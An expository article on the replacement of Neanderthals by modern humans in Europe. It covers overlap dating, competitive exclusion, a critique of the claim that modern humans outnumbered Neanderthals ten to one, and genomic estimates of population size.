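# Numbers and competition in the replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans

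## The two populations and the idea of competitive exclusion

Neanderthals (*Homo neanderthalensis*) were a human species that lived in Europe and western Asia. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates them to roughly 430,000 to 40,000 years ago. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues, 2025) maps 123 fossil sites from the period between 90,000 and 50,000 years ago, from Gibraltar and England to the Altai mountains of Siberia. Modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) evolved in Africa from a line that had separated from the Neanderthal line at least 500,000 years ago. The Neanderthals disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe.

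Researchers have not settled why the Neanderthals disappeared. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) lists four groups of explanations, which are not mutually exclusive: environment, competition, absorption through interbreeding, and demography (the size, growth and movement of the populations). Numbers matter to all four because a population can disappear only by losing more members than it gains. For that reason, people have begun to cite the case in arguments about AI systems, which multiply by copying.

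Neanderthals ceased to exist as a separate population about 40,000 years ago, but they had interbred with modern humans. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) puts the Neanderthal share in the ancestry of people outside Africa today at 2–3%.

### Who was in Europe, and when

Modern humans reached Europe more than once, and the first attempts failed. One possible early trace is a milk tooth from Grotte Mandrin, a cave in southeastern France, in a layer about 54,000 years old. Nobody has dated the tooth itself or confirmed its species from DNA. If it is a modern human tooth as old as the layer, it belonged to a short visit. Djakovic, Key and Soressi (2022), in *Optimal linear estimation models predict 1400–2900 years of overlap*, point out that no further sign of modern humans appears in France for some 12,000 years afterwards.

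The evidence is much firmer at Ranis, a cave site in central Germany. Mylopotamitaki, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Homo sapiens reached the higher latitudes of Europe by 45,000 years ago*, found 13 pieces of human bone there, some in new excavations and some in boxes left over from the 1930s. They tested 11 for mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and all 11 came from *Homo sapiens*. The layers date to between about 47,500 and 43,300 years ago, when the climate was subarctic for part of the time. People stayed at the cave only briefly and in small groups, and carnivores brought in most of the animal bones.

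The Ranis people left no lasting population. Sümer and colleagues sequenced DNA from six of them and found that two were fifth- or sixth-degree relatives of a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, so the people at both sites belonged to one small population. They detected no genetic contribution from it to any later people. The modern humans who lived at Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria around 45,000 years ago did not contribute to later Europeans either. So for several thousand years, groups of modern humans arrived in Europe and died out while Neanderthals survived there.

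The modern human settlement that lasted began about 42,000 years ago. Djakovic and colleagues used 66 radiocarbon measurements to date it in France and northern Spain. Their method uses the spacing of known finds to estimate how far the true first or last occurrence lies beyond the oldest or youngest find. They estimated that modern humans arrived about 42,700 to 42,300 years ago and that the last Neanderthals of France and Belgium lived about 40,900 to 40,500 years ago. The estimated overlap is between 1,400 and 2,900 years, depending on whether one uses the last Neanderthal bones or the last tools usually credited to Neanderthals. All such dates have errors of many centuries, partly because they lie near the limit of the radiocarbon method. The radiocarbon clock also ran almost twice as fast as it should have between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago, and a little modern carbon, such as from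 varnish on a museum bone, can make a specimen look thousands of years too young.

Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped in Europe as a whole, but not necessarily in every region. Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues (2023), in *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, divided the continent into 16 regions and dated the end of Neanderthal tools and the start of modern human ones in each. Along the lower Danube, the two overlapped for at least 4,800 years. In four regions, including Britain and the Carpathians, Neanderthal tools ended before modern human ones began. The estimated length of an overlap can depend heavily on which samples an archaeologist trusts. In the Rhône basin, the central estimates give about 9,500 years of coexistence using the wider set of dates, but about 2,400 using only material with clear signs of human handling.

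### Tool styles as stand-ins for people

Those regional dates are for stone tools, which archaeologists mostly use to track the two populations because the tools are plentiful and human bones from this period are rare. Three styles matter in western Europe. Neanderthals made the Mousterian, a tradition of flake tools. Modern humans made the Aurignacian, which has long narrow blades and small bladelets, and its earliest phase, the Protoaurignacian, marks their arrival about 42,000 years ago. The Châtelperronian came between the two, from about 45,000 to 40,000 years ago, and is found from the Paris Basin to northern Spain. It also has blades, along with bone tools and ornaments. At sites with both Châtelperronian and Protoaurignacian layers, the Protoaurignacian is always on top.

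The match between tool style and species is good at the two ends. In Italy, for example, the late Mousterian occurs only with Neanderthal remains, according to *Buca della Iena and Grotta del Capriolo* (2025). The match is weakest for the Châtelperronian. The case for Neanderthal makers used to rest on two French sites, but the evidence from one of them, Saint-Césaire, is now much weaker. A re-examination of the layer around its Neanderthal skeleton found mostly Mousterian material with a little Châtelperronian mixed in. At the other site, the Grotte du Renne, the Châtelperronian layers hold 64 human remains, 38 of them with Neanderthal traits. Gicqueau, Schuh and colleagues (2023), in *Anatomically modern human in the Châtelperronian hominin collection*, compared the shape of one more bone from those layers, part of a newborn's hip, with the same bone in 32 recent newborns and 2 Neanderthal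 ones. It fell just outside the recent range and well away from the Neanderthals. The find does not settle who made the tools, because two Neanderthals is a small sample and a small bone can move between layers. Djakovic and colleagues still regard Neanderthals as the simplest answer, while *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) links the style to *Homo sapiens* but acknowledges the controversy.

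Some archaeologists had credited the style of leaf-shaped stone points found at Ranis to Neanderthals, but DNA from the site linked the whole style to modern humans. If the Châtelperronian were also reattributed to modern humans, researchers would have to recalculate the overlap in France and redo any comparison of site numbers, including the one behind the well-known estimate that modern humans came to outnumber Neanderthals ten to one.

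### Competitive exclusion

Competitive exclusion, the idea that links population numbers to replacement, comes from ecology. It holds that two species living on exactly the same limited resources cannot coexist indefinitely, and that one will eventually displace the other. The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause supplied the standard demonstration in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He kept two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in tubes with a regular ration of bacteria to eat. Each species multiplied and then levelled off when kept alone. When the two were kept together, both grew at first, but then *Paramecium caudatum* dwindled away while *Paramecium aurelia* took over the tube. When Gause paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, both survived, with one feeding mainly on bacteria suspended in the liquid and the other on yeast at the bottom.

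A population grows until food per head falls to the point where births only just balance deaths. If a second population can still keep births above deaths at that point, perhaps because it wastes less food or finds food that the first one misses, it continues to grow and reduces the food supply further. The first population then has more deaths than births, and it shrinks for as long as the second is there. Competitive exclusion therefore doesn't require fighting. It doesn't require a large difference between the populations either, because a small shortfall that recurs every generation has the same result as a large one but takes longer.

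Competitive exclusion requires two populations to live in the same place and depend on the same limited resources for long enough. Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues stress that competitors can coexist when resources and ways of life allow it, as Gause's third species did, though in their view Neanderthals and modern humans ate much the same prey. A period of 1,400 to 2,900 years is roughly 55 to 115 generations at 25 years each, which is long enough for small differences to matter. In the Carpathians, the tools suggest that Neanderthals had gone before modern humans arrived. If the dates are right, local competition cannot have contributed to their disappearance there. Unlike Gause's species, Neanderthals and modern humans interbred, so one population could also have disappeared by being absorbed into the other.

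### What "numerical advantage" can mean

People who say that modern humans replaced Neanderthals by force of numbers may mean that more modern humans kept arriving, that the land supported more of them per square kilometre, or that they multiplied faster. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose two distant valleys each have food for 200 people, and both are full. An epidemic then halves both populations. One grows back at 1% a year and reaches 200 in about 70 years, while the other grows at 0.25% and takes about 280. In most centuries, a visitor counting camps would find no difference between the valleys, because the faster-growing population is no denser once both are full.

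Now suppose that the slower-growing population learns to catch fish and rabbits, so that its valley can feed 400. Ecologists call this limit the carrying capacity, the largest population that an area can support with a given way of life. The population still grows at only 0.25% a year when food is plentiful, but it will end up twice as dense. If it shares a valley with a rival that can't grow past 200, it will still be growing when the rival has stopped, so a higher carrying capacity can lead to exclusion.

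Continued immigration can gradually replace a resident population even if the newcomers are no better at finding food or raising children. If 20 such newcomers arrive each generation in a valley that can feed only its 200 residents, 20 of the 220 people must die or leave, and which ones do is a matter of chance. After eight generations, the original residents' line makes up less than half of the valley's population on average. If immigration stops, the newcomers' share no longer tends to grow.

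A count of camps is mainly evidence of density. It gives little information about growth rates, and it cannot by itself distinguish people born in a region from people who moved there. The Ranis population shows that arrival alone may have little effect when the group is small and no others follow.

### Heads and genes

Population size can also be stated in two ways, which are not interchangeable. The census population is the number of people alive. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one does. It is usually well below the census because children and the old do not breed, because some adults leave many descendants and others none, and because a few centuries of low numbers reduce diversity that later growth is slow to restore. Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, cite estimates for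 Neanderthals of at most 70,000 people for the census, across the whole of Europe and Asia, and 1,000 to 5,000 for the effective size, which are compatible because they measure different things.

An effective size also applies to a particular period. Sümer and colleagues measured it in two ways for the Ranis and Zlatý kůň people. The first was heterozygosity, the share of positions in the genome at which the copies from mother and father differ, which reflects population size over a very long time. They found 7 or 8 such positions in every 10,000, about four times the Neanderthal figure and normal for modern humans outside Africa. The second was how much of the genome lay in long stretches with no such differences, which build up when parents share recent ancestors. This gave an effective size of only about 300 over the preceding 50 generations or so. The two results are consistent because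 these people came from a large ancestral population and had recently become very few. Comparing the long-term figure for one species with the recent figure for the other would therefore give a meaningless ratio.

### What a model can establish

Much of the argument about numbers relies on mathematical models and computer simulations. A modeller chooses starting populations, birth and death rates, food and migration, and calculates how the populations change. If the Neanderthals in the model disappear within a few thousand years, the modeller has shown that the assumed cause would have been enough, but not that it was the actual cause, because different assumptions can produce the same result. Neanderthals disappear in models that give modern humans an advantage, and also in neutral models, in which neither population has any advantage in survival or reproduction.

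Currie and Meneganzin, who are philosophers of science, make this point against neutral models in particular. They argue that such models show extinction was possible without any difference in ability between the species, but give no reason to prefer that explanation for what happened. They add that "demographic" and "neutral" are different ideas, since the fact that Neanderthals were few does not imply that they were equal to modern humans in every respect that affected survival.

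Currie and Meneganzin's larger objection is that demography can never fully explain a particular extinction, because something must also explain why the population was small. If Neanderthals were few because their hunting fed fewer people per square kilometre, then "they were few" and "they hunted less efficiently" are parts of the same account, and it makes little sense to ask which one caused the extinction. They accept that numbers can make a difference, since larger and better-connected Neanderthal populations might have disappeared later, or differently, or not at all. Their position seems right, and it undercuts the phrase "demography alone" but not the models' calculations.

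Even if a model shows that a cause could have been enough to replace the Neanderthals, evidence from outside the model is needed to show that it did. The real population sizes and rates must fall within the range in which the model produces replacement, and its predictions, such as the order in which modern humans replaced Neanderthals in different regions or the genes left behind, must match the record better than those of rival models. A negative result can be more informative. If no plausible birth rate or migration rate eliminates the Neanderthals in the time available, that cause did not act alone.

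## Counting sites and stone tools: did modern humans outnumber Neanderthals ten to one?

The best-known figure for relative numbers comes from southwestern France. Paul Mellars and Jennifer French, archaeologists at Cambridge, published it in *Science* in 2011 in *Tenfold Population Increase in Western Europe at the Neandertal–to–Modern Human Transition*. They concluded that modern humans had outnumbered Neanderthals by nine or ten to one, and that this advantage must have been a powerful, perhaps overwhelming, factor in the outcome. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement, they chose the region because it has the largest concentration of Neanderthal and early modern human sites in Europe. The region may not be typical for the same reason, and World Archaeology's *The demise of Neanderthals* said the finding must hold for the rest of the continent before it can explain what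 happened there.

### The calculation

Mellars and French started with a database of sites that Pierre-Yves Demars of the University of Bordeaux had compiled for an area of 75,000 square kilometres. *Modern Humans 10, Neandertals 1* (2011), a news report on the study, lists 26 late Mousterian sites (55,000 to 44,000 years ago), 37 Châtelperronian sites (44,000 to 40,250) and 147 Aurignacian sites (40,250 to 35,000). Mellars and French attributed the first two groups to Neanderthals and the third to modern humans.

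They then compared how large the sites were and how densely people had littered them with retouched tools and the bones of hoofed animals. Retouched tools are stone pieces whose edges someone has reworked by chipping. From the bones, they estimated how much meat the animals would have supplied. French's later review of the field, *Demography and the Palaeolithic archaeological record*, gives the averages for the last two periods. The site rates and ratios below are calculated from the published figures.

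| | Châtelperronian | Aurignacian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 37 | 147 | 4.0 |
| Length of period (years) | 3,750 | 5,250 | 1.4 |
| Sites per 1,000 years | 9.9 | 28.0 | 2.8 |
| Mean site area (m²) | 64.7 | 243.8 | 3.8 |
| Retouched tools per m² per 1,000 years | 9.7 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| Meat (kg) per m² per 1,000 years | 84.6 | 152.8 | 1.8 |

The news report describes Aurignacian sites as twice as large on average, and the published factor evidently relies on a similar figure. Multiplying 2.8 by 2 and by 1.8 gives about 10. *Did Homo sapiens outnumber Neanderthals* (2011), a blog post by a reader of the paper, puts the first ratio at about 2.5, which lowers the product to 9.

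Using the mean areas in French's review instead of the rough doubling gives a product of about 19. Means are a poor guide here because a few very large sites can raise them. French (2015), in *The demography of the Upper Palaeolithic hunter–gatherers of Southwestern France*, found a median area of only 87 square metres for 26 Aurignacian occupations in caves and rock shelters.

### Why multiply?

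Mellars and French argued for multiplying the three results because they regarded them as independent measures of population. But independent measures of the same thing should be averaged. If three thermometers each read 20 degrees, the best estimate of the temperature is 20 degrees, not the product of the readings. If the number, size and density of sites are separate measures of population, the best single estimate is the average of the three results, which makes modern humans about 2.2 times as numerous as Neanderthals.

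Multiplying the three results makes sense if they are parts of one quantity. The number of sites times their area times the tools per square metre gives the total number of tools left in the region. If every person discards tools at the same rate, that total divided by the length of the period is proportional to the number of people, however they spread themselves over the landscape. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it requires only one division by time, and Mellars and French divided both the site count and the density by the length of the period. Because the Aurignacian is the longer period, the extra division lowers its lead by a factor of 1.4. Removing it raises the result from 10 to about 14, or to 27 with the larger figure for site area.

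Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, a specialist in prehistoric populations at the French research agency CNRS, accepted multiplying the measures and remarked that adding them instead would still make modern humans more than five times as numerous. The sum is weak support, because two identical populations would score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

So even if every site is accepted, the same data can yield a ratio anywhere from about 2 to 27, depending on how it is calculated, and ten is one of several defensible results.

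### From rubbish to people

The total-rubbish argument works only if each Neanderthal left as much rubbish per year as each modern human, and if the same share of it lies in places that archaeologists have found. Most known sites are caves and rock shelters, which protect their contents and attract excavators. Suppose the two populations were the same size, but Neanderthals spent a quarter of their nights in these shelters and modern humans spent half. Modern humans would then appear twice as numerous.

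Critics raised this point immediately. Erik Trinkaus, a specialist in Neanderthal anatomy, told AP that archaeologists had long ago rejected estimating populations by pooling sites and tool counts over millennia. He said a highly mobile group leaves far fewer recognisable sites than one that stays in one place for much of the year and piles up its rubbish there. James O'Connell, an anthropologist at the University of Utah, noted that some Australian hunter-gatherers spread their camps over areas ten times as large as those of the San of the Kalahari. Camping habits alone can therefore produce a bigger difference in site area than the one between the Châtelperronian and the Aurignacian.

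French answers in her review that the measures can be checked against one another. If modern humans had simply stayed longer in each place, their sites should be richer but fewer, whereas in southwestern France the sites became both richer and more numerous. She adds that several of the area estimates come from different layers of the same site, where Châtelperronian groups used a small part of the space although they had room to spread. The second point is good, since a small patch of rubbish can hardly come from a large camp. The first is weaker, because if short stays leave traces too faint to recognise, as Trinkaus supposes, longer stays would increase the number of known sites as well as their richness.

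Differences in tool-making can also distort the counts. People who resharpen a flint many times discard fewer tools than people who drop it when it is blunt, and people who use plain flakes or bone points leave fewer retouched stones. The meat estimates are a useful check because they don't depend on how anyone made tools, and they show the same 1.8-fold increase. However, they come from fewer sites, and an error in the length of a period or the area of an excavation would affect both densities by the same factor.

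In a 2015 study, French herself applied the same kinds of measure to 542 sites in a slightly smaller part of the region, covering the whole of the Upper Palaeolithic, from the Aurignacian to about 11,500 years ago. Everyone in this sample was a modern human. In caves and shelters, the median density of retouched tools ranged from 40.0 per square metre per 1,000 years in one period to 5.8 in another, though none of the differences in density between periods was statistically significant. The measures also disagreed with one another, and the period with the fewest tools had the most meat. If tool density can vary sevenfold among modern humans, a 1.8-fold increase between Neanderthals and modern humans is weak evidence that the population grew.

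In a footnote, French asked whether this makes the tenfold figure an overestimate, or whether the measures' agreement at the earlier transition is more impressive because they disagree later. The first reading seems better. Three measures unrelated to population would all change in the same direction by chance one time in four, so their agreement needn't mean much.

### Survival, dating and the makers of the Châtelperronian

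Older sites have had longer to erode or disappear under sediment, which makes earlier populations look smaller. But the midpoints of the Châtelperronian and the Aurignacian are only about 4,500 years apart, and both have been exposed to the same processes for nearly 40,000 years since, so gradual loss can explain only a small part of a 2.8-fold difference. How easily archaeologists can recognize each period may matter more. They assign undated sites to a period by its characteristic tools, so they identify more sites from periods with distinctive tools. Excavators in the early twentieth century also tended to lump several layers together.

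Dating has a larger effect. The rate of 9.9 sites per 1,000 years depends on how long the Châtelperronian lasted, which nobody knows to within a thousand years. The Aurignacian had 3.8 times as many sites per 1,000 years if the Châtelperronian lasted 5,000 years, but 1.9 times as many if it lasted 2,500.

Twenty-six late Mousterian sites in 11,000 years is a rate of 2.4 per 1,000 years, so the rate rose more than fourfold from the Mousterian to the Châtelperronian. Mellars and French assume that Neanderthals made both, which means the increase between two groups of Neanderthals is larger than the increase between Neanderthals and modern humans. Neanderthals in the region may really have multiplied, which would be hard to reconcile with any account in which they were already in decline. More probably, poor dating and the loss of older sites account for much of the first increase, in which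 case they may also have contributed to the second.

If modern humans made the Châtelperronian, as some archaeologists suspect, the tenfold increase took place within one species and is not direct evidence about Neanderthals. Modern human sites would then have to be compared with late Mousterian ones, and the gap in site rates would widen. Counting all 184 Châtelperronian and Aurignacian sites as modern human gives 20.4 per 1,000 years, nearly nine times the Mousterian rate. This wider gap would not support the original calculation, because the Mousterian count is the most vulnerable to site loss and misdating.

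### The exchange of 2013

Dogandžić and McPherron (2013), in *Demography and the demise of Neandertals*, a formal comment on the paper, called it "courageous" and its methods "rarely reliable", as French records in her review. Among other things, they criticised the assumption that a site could be occupied throughout the period it belongs to.

This assumption matters because Mellars and French calculated their densities by dividing the finds at each site by the full length of the period. A shelter may have been habitable for only part of that time, or floods may have carried away some of its layers. If the surviving Châtelperronian layers represent half of the 3,750 years and the Aurignacian layers represent all of theirs, the Châtelperronian tool density doubles to 19.4, slightly above the Aurignacian's 17.6. The error could equally be in the other direction, making the true difference larger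 than the calculated one. Without independent evidence of how long each shelter was in use, we can't tell from the densities whether the difference is real.

The tenfold estimate falls if some of the measures behind it are excluded. Without the density measure, the published site counts and the doubled site area still give a ratio of 5.7. If area is also excluded, on the grounds that repeated visits enlarge a site, the ratio is 2.8, with a range of roughly 2 to 4 because the length of the Châtelperronian is uncertain.

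Mellars and French published a reply in the same year, and French has continued to defend using several measures together. In her review she concedes that different behaviour can produce the same archaeological pattern, and that demonstrating a change in population is among the hardest problems in the field. She also argues that archaeologists should look for long-term trends in population rather than exact numbers. That position is sound, but it supports the claim that there were more people in the Aurignacian much better than it supports the claim that there were ten times more.

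João Zilhão, an archaeologist at the University of Barcelona, told AP that the way of estimating population was outdated, and that the genetic and fossil evidence showed assimilation, not replacement. He and Mellars had long disagreed. *The Protoaurignacian Didn't Trigger Anything* (2015) contrasts their accounts. In Mellars's, repeated waves of newcomers rapidly displaced Neanderthals through competition, with little or no interbreeding, whereas in Zilhão's, Neanderthals persisted for longer and mixed with the arrivals.

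Zilhão was right about the interbreeding, but numbers still matter under assimilation, because the larger of two merging populations supplies most of their descendants' ancestry. If modern humans and Neanderthals had mixed completely at ten to one, their descendants would have about 9% Neanderthal ancestry, but people outside Africa today have only 2–3%. If modern humans simply absorbed the Neanderthals, either the ratio was even more lopsided or some later process removed or diluted Neanderthal genes.

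### Other regions and other evidence

In the Swabian Jura, a limestone upland in southwestern Germany, Conard and colleagues (2012) compared the density of stone finds in cave layers from before and after modern humans arrived. French's review cites the result as a second case of a large increase. Because recent digs recover tiny chips that earlier excavators threw away, the researchers counted only pieces longer than two centimetres. They did not adjust for the different lengths of the periods. If the Neanderthal layers took longer to build up than the Aurignacian ones, the adjustment would widen the gap, and if they built up faster, it would narrow it. A higher density could also reflect longer or more frequent visits rather than larger groups.

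Small animal remains provide evidence of population size that doesn't rely on counting sites. Mary Stiner and colleagues, whose work French reviews, reasoned that people catch tortoises first because tortoises are slow, but that tortoise populations recover poorly from hunting. Hares and partridges are hard to catch and breed quickly. A shift from tortoises to hares and partridges therefore suggests that more people were hunting the same ground. Stiner's team found more varied small game in the Upper Palaeolithic than in the Middle Palaeolithic in Italy, Israel and Turkey. But a change of climate could also alter the supply of small animals, and better nets or snares could bring in more hares without population growth.

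The evidence from animal bones is mixed. Eugène Morin argued in *Evidence for declines in human population densities during the early Upper Paleolithic* (2008) that the population of western Europe fell at this time. At Saint-Césaire in western France, the animals people ate became less varied in the early Aurignacian, with reindeer dominating. Reindeer herds come and go with the seasons, so people who depended on them would have faced more frequent shortages. French criticizes Morin for drawing a regional conclusion from one site, relying on comparisons with inland North America, and offering no separate evidence of a decline. Morin's chapter *An Alternative Look at the Middle to Upper Paleolithic Transition* partly answers the first criticism by comparing 15 bone assemblages. Inferring a smaller population from a narrower diet is still indirect, but no more so than inferring population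 from stone tools.

### How many people were there?

A modeller can't work out from a ratio alone whether a region held 50 people or 5,000. Bocquet-Appel and colleagues (2005) made the first widely used estimate of Europe's total population in the Aurignacian. They took population densities from recent hunter-gatherers, applied them to the end of the Ice Age, and worked backwards using the change in the number of sites from one period to the next. Their central estimate was 4,424 people, with a range of 1,738 to 28,359.

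Schmidt and Zimmermann (2019), in *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian*, used a different method and arrived at an even smaller number. They mapped Aurignacian sites in western and central Europe and drew boundaries around the clusters, called core areas. They traced the stone at each site to its sources and used the area between the site and those sources to estimate the territory one group covered in a year. They then divided each core area by the typical territory to get the number of groups, and assumed 42.5 people per group, the average for the large seasonal camps of 16 recent hunter-gatherer peoples.

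For southwestern France, the core area was 31,430 square kilometres and the typical territory 3,053, which gives about 10 groups, or 440 people. Across all 13 core areas, the total was about 1,500, with a range of roughly 900 to 3,800. (The paper's summary gives 800 to 3,300.) The total leaves out southern Iberia, Britain and parts of Italy and the Balkans, where the record was too sparse or too late for the method.

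In *Approaching prehistoric demography*, a later paper from the same research group, Schmidt, Hilpert and colleagues (2020) again estimate a total of about 1,500 people, in 36 groups of about 43 (with a range of 21 to 90 groups). They spread these people over 2.3 million square kilometres instead of 1.5 million, which lowers the average density from about 0.10 to 0.07 people per 100 square kilometres. They accept that their densities are lower than those from other methods, and explain that they treat gaps between clusters of sites as land that people rarely used.

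Different methods give very different population estimates. Schmidt and Zimmermann cite a model based on climate and recent hunter-gatherers that predicted 4.4 people per 100 square kilometres in Europe around 30,000 years ago. This is more than 40 times their own estimate for the Aurignacian, which was somewhat earlier. The uncertainty about the absolute number of modern humans is thus several times larger than the supposed tenfold gap between them and Neanderthals.

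These totals also allow a rough check on that gap. The 2011 blog post divided Bocquet-Appel's 4,424 by nine and got 491 Neanderthals for all of Europe, which its author found hard to believe. Most genetic estimates of even the Neanderthals' effective population size are higher than that. Dividing Schmidt and Zimmermann's figure for southwestern France by nine gives 44 Neanderthals, about one band, in the richest Neanderthal region on the continent. Schmidt and Zimmermann cite simulations in which a population needs about 150 people to last for several generations, so a band of 44 could have survived only as part of a wider network. Either the tenfold ratio is too high, the estimates of modern humans are too low, or both.

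Some published Neanderthal totals assume the tenfold ratio, so they are not independent evidence for it. Bocquet-Appel and Degioanni (2013) proposed 80 to 1,300 Neanderthals for southwestern France, against 795 to 12,980 modern humans in the Aurignacian. They calculated the Neanderthal range by applying Mellars and French's tenfold difference to the modern human range.

### Before, during or after?

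Even if the factor of ten is accurate, it doesn't show whether modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals while both were alive. In Mellars and French's chronology, the Châtelperronian ends and the Aurignacian begins 40,250 years ago. They compared an average over the 3,750 years before that date with an average over the 5,250 years after it, so they never compared two populations living at the same time.

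The counts can't show how many modern humans arrived, although the University of Cambridge announced that they had entered the region in at least ten times the numbers of the Neanderthals already there. Newcomers who only equaled the Neanderthals in number on arrival could have grown by 0.1% a year and stopped growing after about 2,700 years, at 15 times their original number. Their average over 5,250 years would then be ten times the Neanderthal population, even though they would have less than doubled in the first 500 years. If the two populations overlapped for only 1,400 years, the lower estimate for France and northern Spain, most of the growth would have come after the Neanderthals had gone.

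Finer divisions of the Aurignacian give mixed results. In French's 2015 study, southwestern France has about 30 sites per 1,000 years in the early Aurignacian and 31 in the late Aurignacian, so the number of sites was high from the start of her sequence. But median tool density in the early Aurignacian was only 6.8 per square metre per 1,000 years, the lowest of any phase with enough data to compare in the Aurignacian or the Gravettian, the style that followed. It is also below the Châtelperronian mean of 9.7, though a median and a mean are not strictly comparable. French's early phase starts 39,500 years ago, at least 1,000 years after the estimated date of the last Neanderthals in France and Belgium, so the replacement there was probably over by the time of even her earliest figures.

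Schmidt and Zimmermann's maps suggest that the modern human population grew during the Aurignacian. They split the sites into an early phase, which includes the Protoaurignacian, and a later one. Between the two, the number of sites in their study area rose from 87 to 267, and the core areas grew from 81,900 to 128,600 square kilometres, expanding markedly in southwestern France. They did not estimate the population of each phase because they couldn't divide the evidence on stone transport by phase. Later sites may also be easier to find or identify. Still, the increase in area suggests that a good part of the modern human population of the Aurignacian as a whole was not there at the beginning.

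The modern human population on the Atlantic coast of France may even have shrunk while Neanderthals still survived. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* simulates modern humans spreading quickly to that coast, where their density rises for about 1,500 years, then drops sharply when a severe cold phase begins around 41,150 years ago. This would put a first peak before the last Neanderthals disappeared and a low point during the Neanderthals' final centuries. The simulation can't date a real decline, but its result agrees with Morin's argument about reindeer and with the low tool density in French's early phase.

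The evidence for a surge at the moment of contact is therefore poor, but there is better evidence that the region's population eventually rose. That rise matters even if it came too late to cause the replacement. If modern humans had taken over the Neanderthals' hunting grounds and lived off them equally well, the total population would have stayed about the same. A lasting increase means that either prey had become more plentiful or modern humans got more food from the same land. In the second case, they would have had a higher carrying capacity from early on, which could have let them displace the Neanderthals long before they were numerous enough to leave ten times as many remains.

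## What DNA says about the size of the two populations

DNA provides evidence of population size that doesn't depend on how people camped or made tools. Everyone has two copies of each stretch of the genome, one from each parent. Traced back through the generations, the two copies eventually meet in a single ancestor. They meet sooner in a small population because each generation has fewer people they could have come from. In an idealised population of N people who mate at random, the chance of meeting is 1/(2N) in each generation, so the two copies meet 2N generations back on average.

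Mutations make it possible to estimate that time. If each copy picks up μ mutations per position per generation, the two copies will differ at a share of positions equal to 2 × 2N × μ, or 4Nμ. Dividing this share, called the heterozygosity, by 4μ gives the effective population size. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues sequenced the genome of a Neanderthal woman from Goyet, a cave in Belgium, and found 1.51 differences per 10,000 positions. A rate of 1.45 mutations per 100 million positions per generation gives an effective size of about 2,600 for her population. The two copies of an average stretch of her genome descend from a single copy that existed some 5,200 generations, or 150,000 years, before she lived.

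That figure is an average over a very long time, but one genome can also show how the size changed. Chromosomes exchange pieces in every generation, so the two copies of different stretches trace back to different common ancestors. A method called PSMC (pairwise sequentially Markovian coalescent) divides the genome into windows of 100 positions, marks those where the two copies differ, and uses the spacing of the marked windows to estimate how long ago each stretch's common ancestor lived. If an unusually large share of the stretches without a more recent common ancestor have one in a certain period, the effective size was small then.

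PSMC is least reliable for the last few thousand years of a person's ancestry, because few stretches of the genome have a common ancestor that recent. For late Neanderthals, this is the period just before they disappeared. When Bossoms Mesa and colleagues used PSMC to date the Goyet woman by comparing her genome with one from Croatia, the possible ages ranged from about 30,000 years to slightly in the future.

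The long identical stretches of DNA that a child inherits from related parents give better information about recent generations. Recombination shortens these stretches, so a long one points to a recent shared ancestor. Geneticists measure them in centimorgans, and a stretch one centimorgan long has about a 1% chance of being broken each time a parent passes it on. Stretches from an ancestor five generations back average 10 centimorgans, and those from 20 generations back average 2.5. The child of first cousins has about 6% of the genome in identical stretches, beyond what is normal in the population.

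### Five Neanderthal genomes

Researchers have sequenced five Neanderthal genomes to high quality. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains* (Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026) added the genome of a man from Denisova Cave in Siberia and compared it with the others. The table combines its results with those for Goyet, and takes the heterozygosity range for Chagyrskaya and Vindija from *Genetic Evidence for Geographic Structure within the Neanderthal Population* (Rogers, 2024). The effective sizes come from the formula above.

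| Genome | Age (years) | Differences per 10,000 positions | Effective size | Share in identical stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denisova 5, Siberia (the "Altai Neanderthal") | 120,000 | 1.7 | 2,900 | 20% |
| Denisova 17, Siberia | 110,000 | 1.2 | 2,100 | 24% |
| Chagyrskaya 8, Siberia | 60,000–80,000 | 1.5–2.0 | 2,600–3,400 | 20% |
| Vindija 33.19, Croatia | 45,000–54,000 | 1.5–2.0 | 2,600–3,400 | 14% |
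| Goyet, Belgium | 45,000 | 1.5 | 2,600 | 7–22% |
| Three ancient modern humans | 7,000–45,000 | 6–8 | 10,000–14,000 | 1–6% |

The three Siberian Neanderthals had parents or other recent ancestors who were close kin. The review *Ancient genomics* says the Altai woman's parents were about as closely related as half-siblings. Massilani and colleagues suggest first cousins or double first cousins, the latter of whom share as much DNA as half-siblings. Other researchers have low-quality genomes from 11 individuals at Chagyrskaya, several of whom were closely related to one another.

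Massilani and colleagues also estimated the size of local groups. They simulated networks of groups, varying the size and number of the groups and the migration between them, and looked for the networks that best reproduced the identical stretches in each genome. Under realistic rates of migration, the best fit for the Siberian Neanderthals was a group of fewer than 50. It was more than 50 for the Vindija woman, a European Neanderthal, and also for a modern human man who lived at Ust'-Ishim in western Siberia about 45,000 years ago. This is one of the few comparisons that apply the same method to both species at about the same date. A threshold of 50 is crude, though, and the Ust'-Ishim man could have belonged to a much larger group than the Vindija woman did.

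Over longer periods, Neanderthal populations were clearly smaller than those of modern humans. Small populations drift apart genetically faster than large ones because chance changes the frequency of each variant more each generation. Massilani and colleagues found that eastern and western Neanderthals differed from each other slightly more than the Mbuti of Central Africa and the highlanders of New Guinea do today, although the Neanderthals had been separated for less than half as long.

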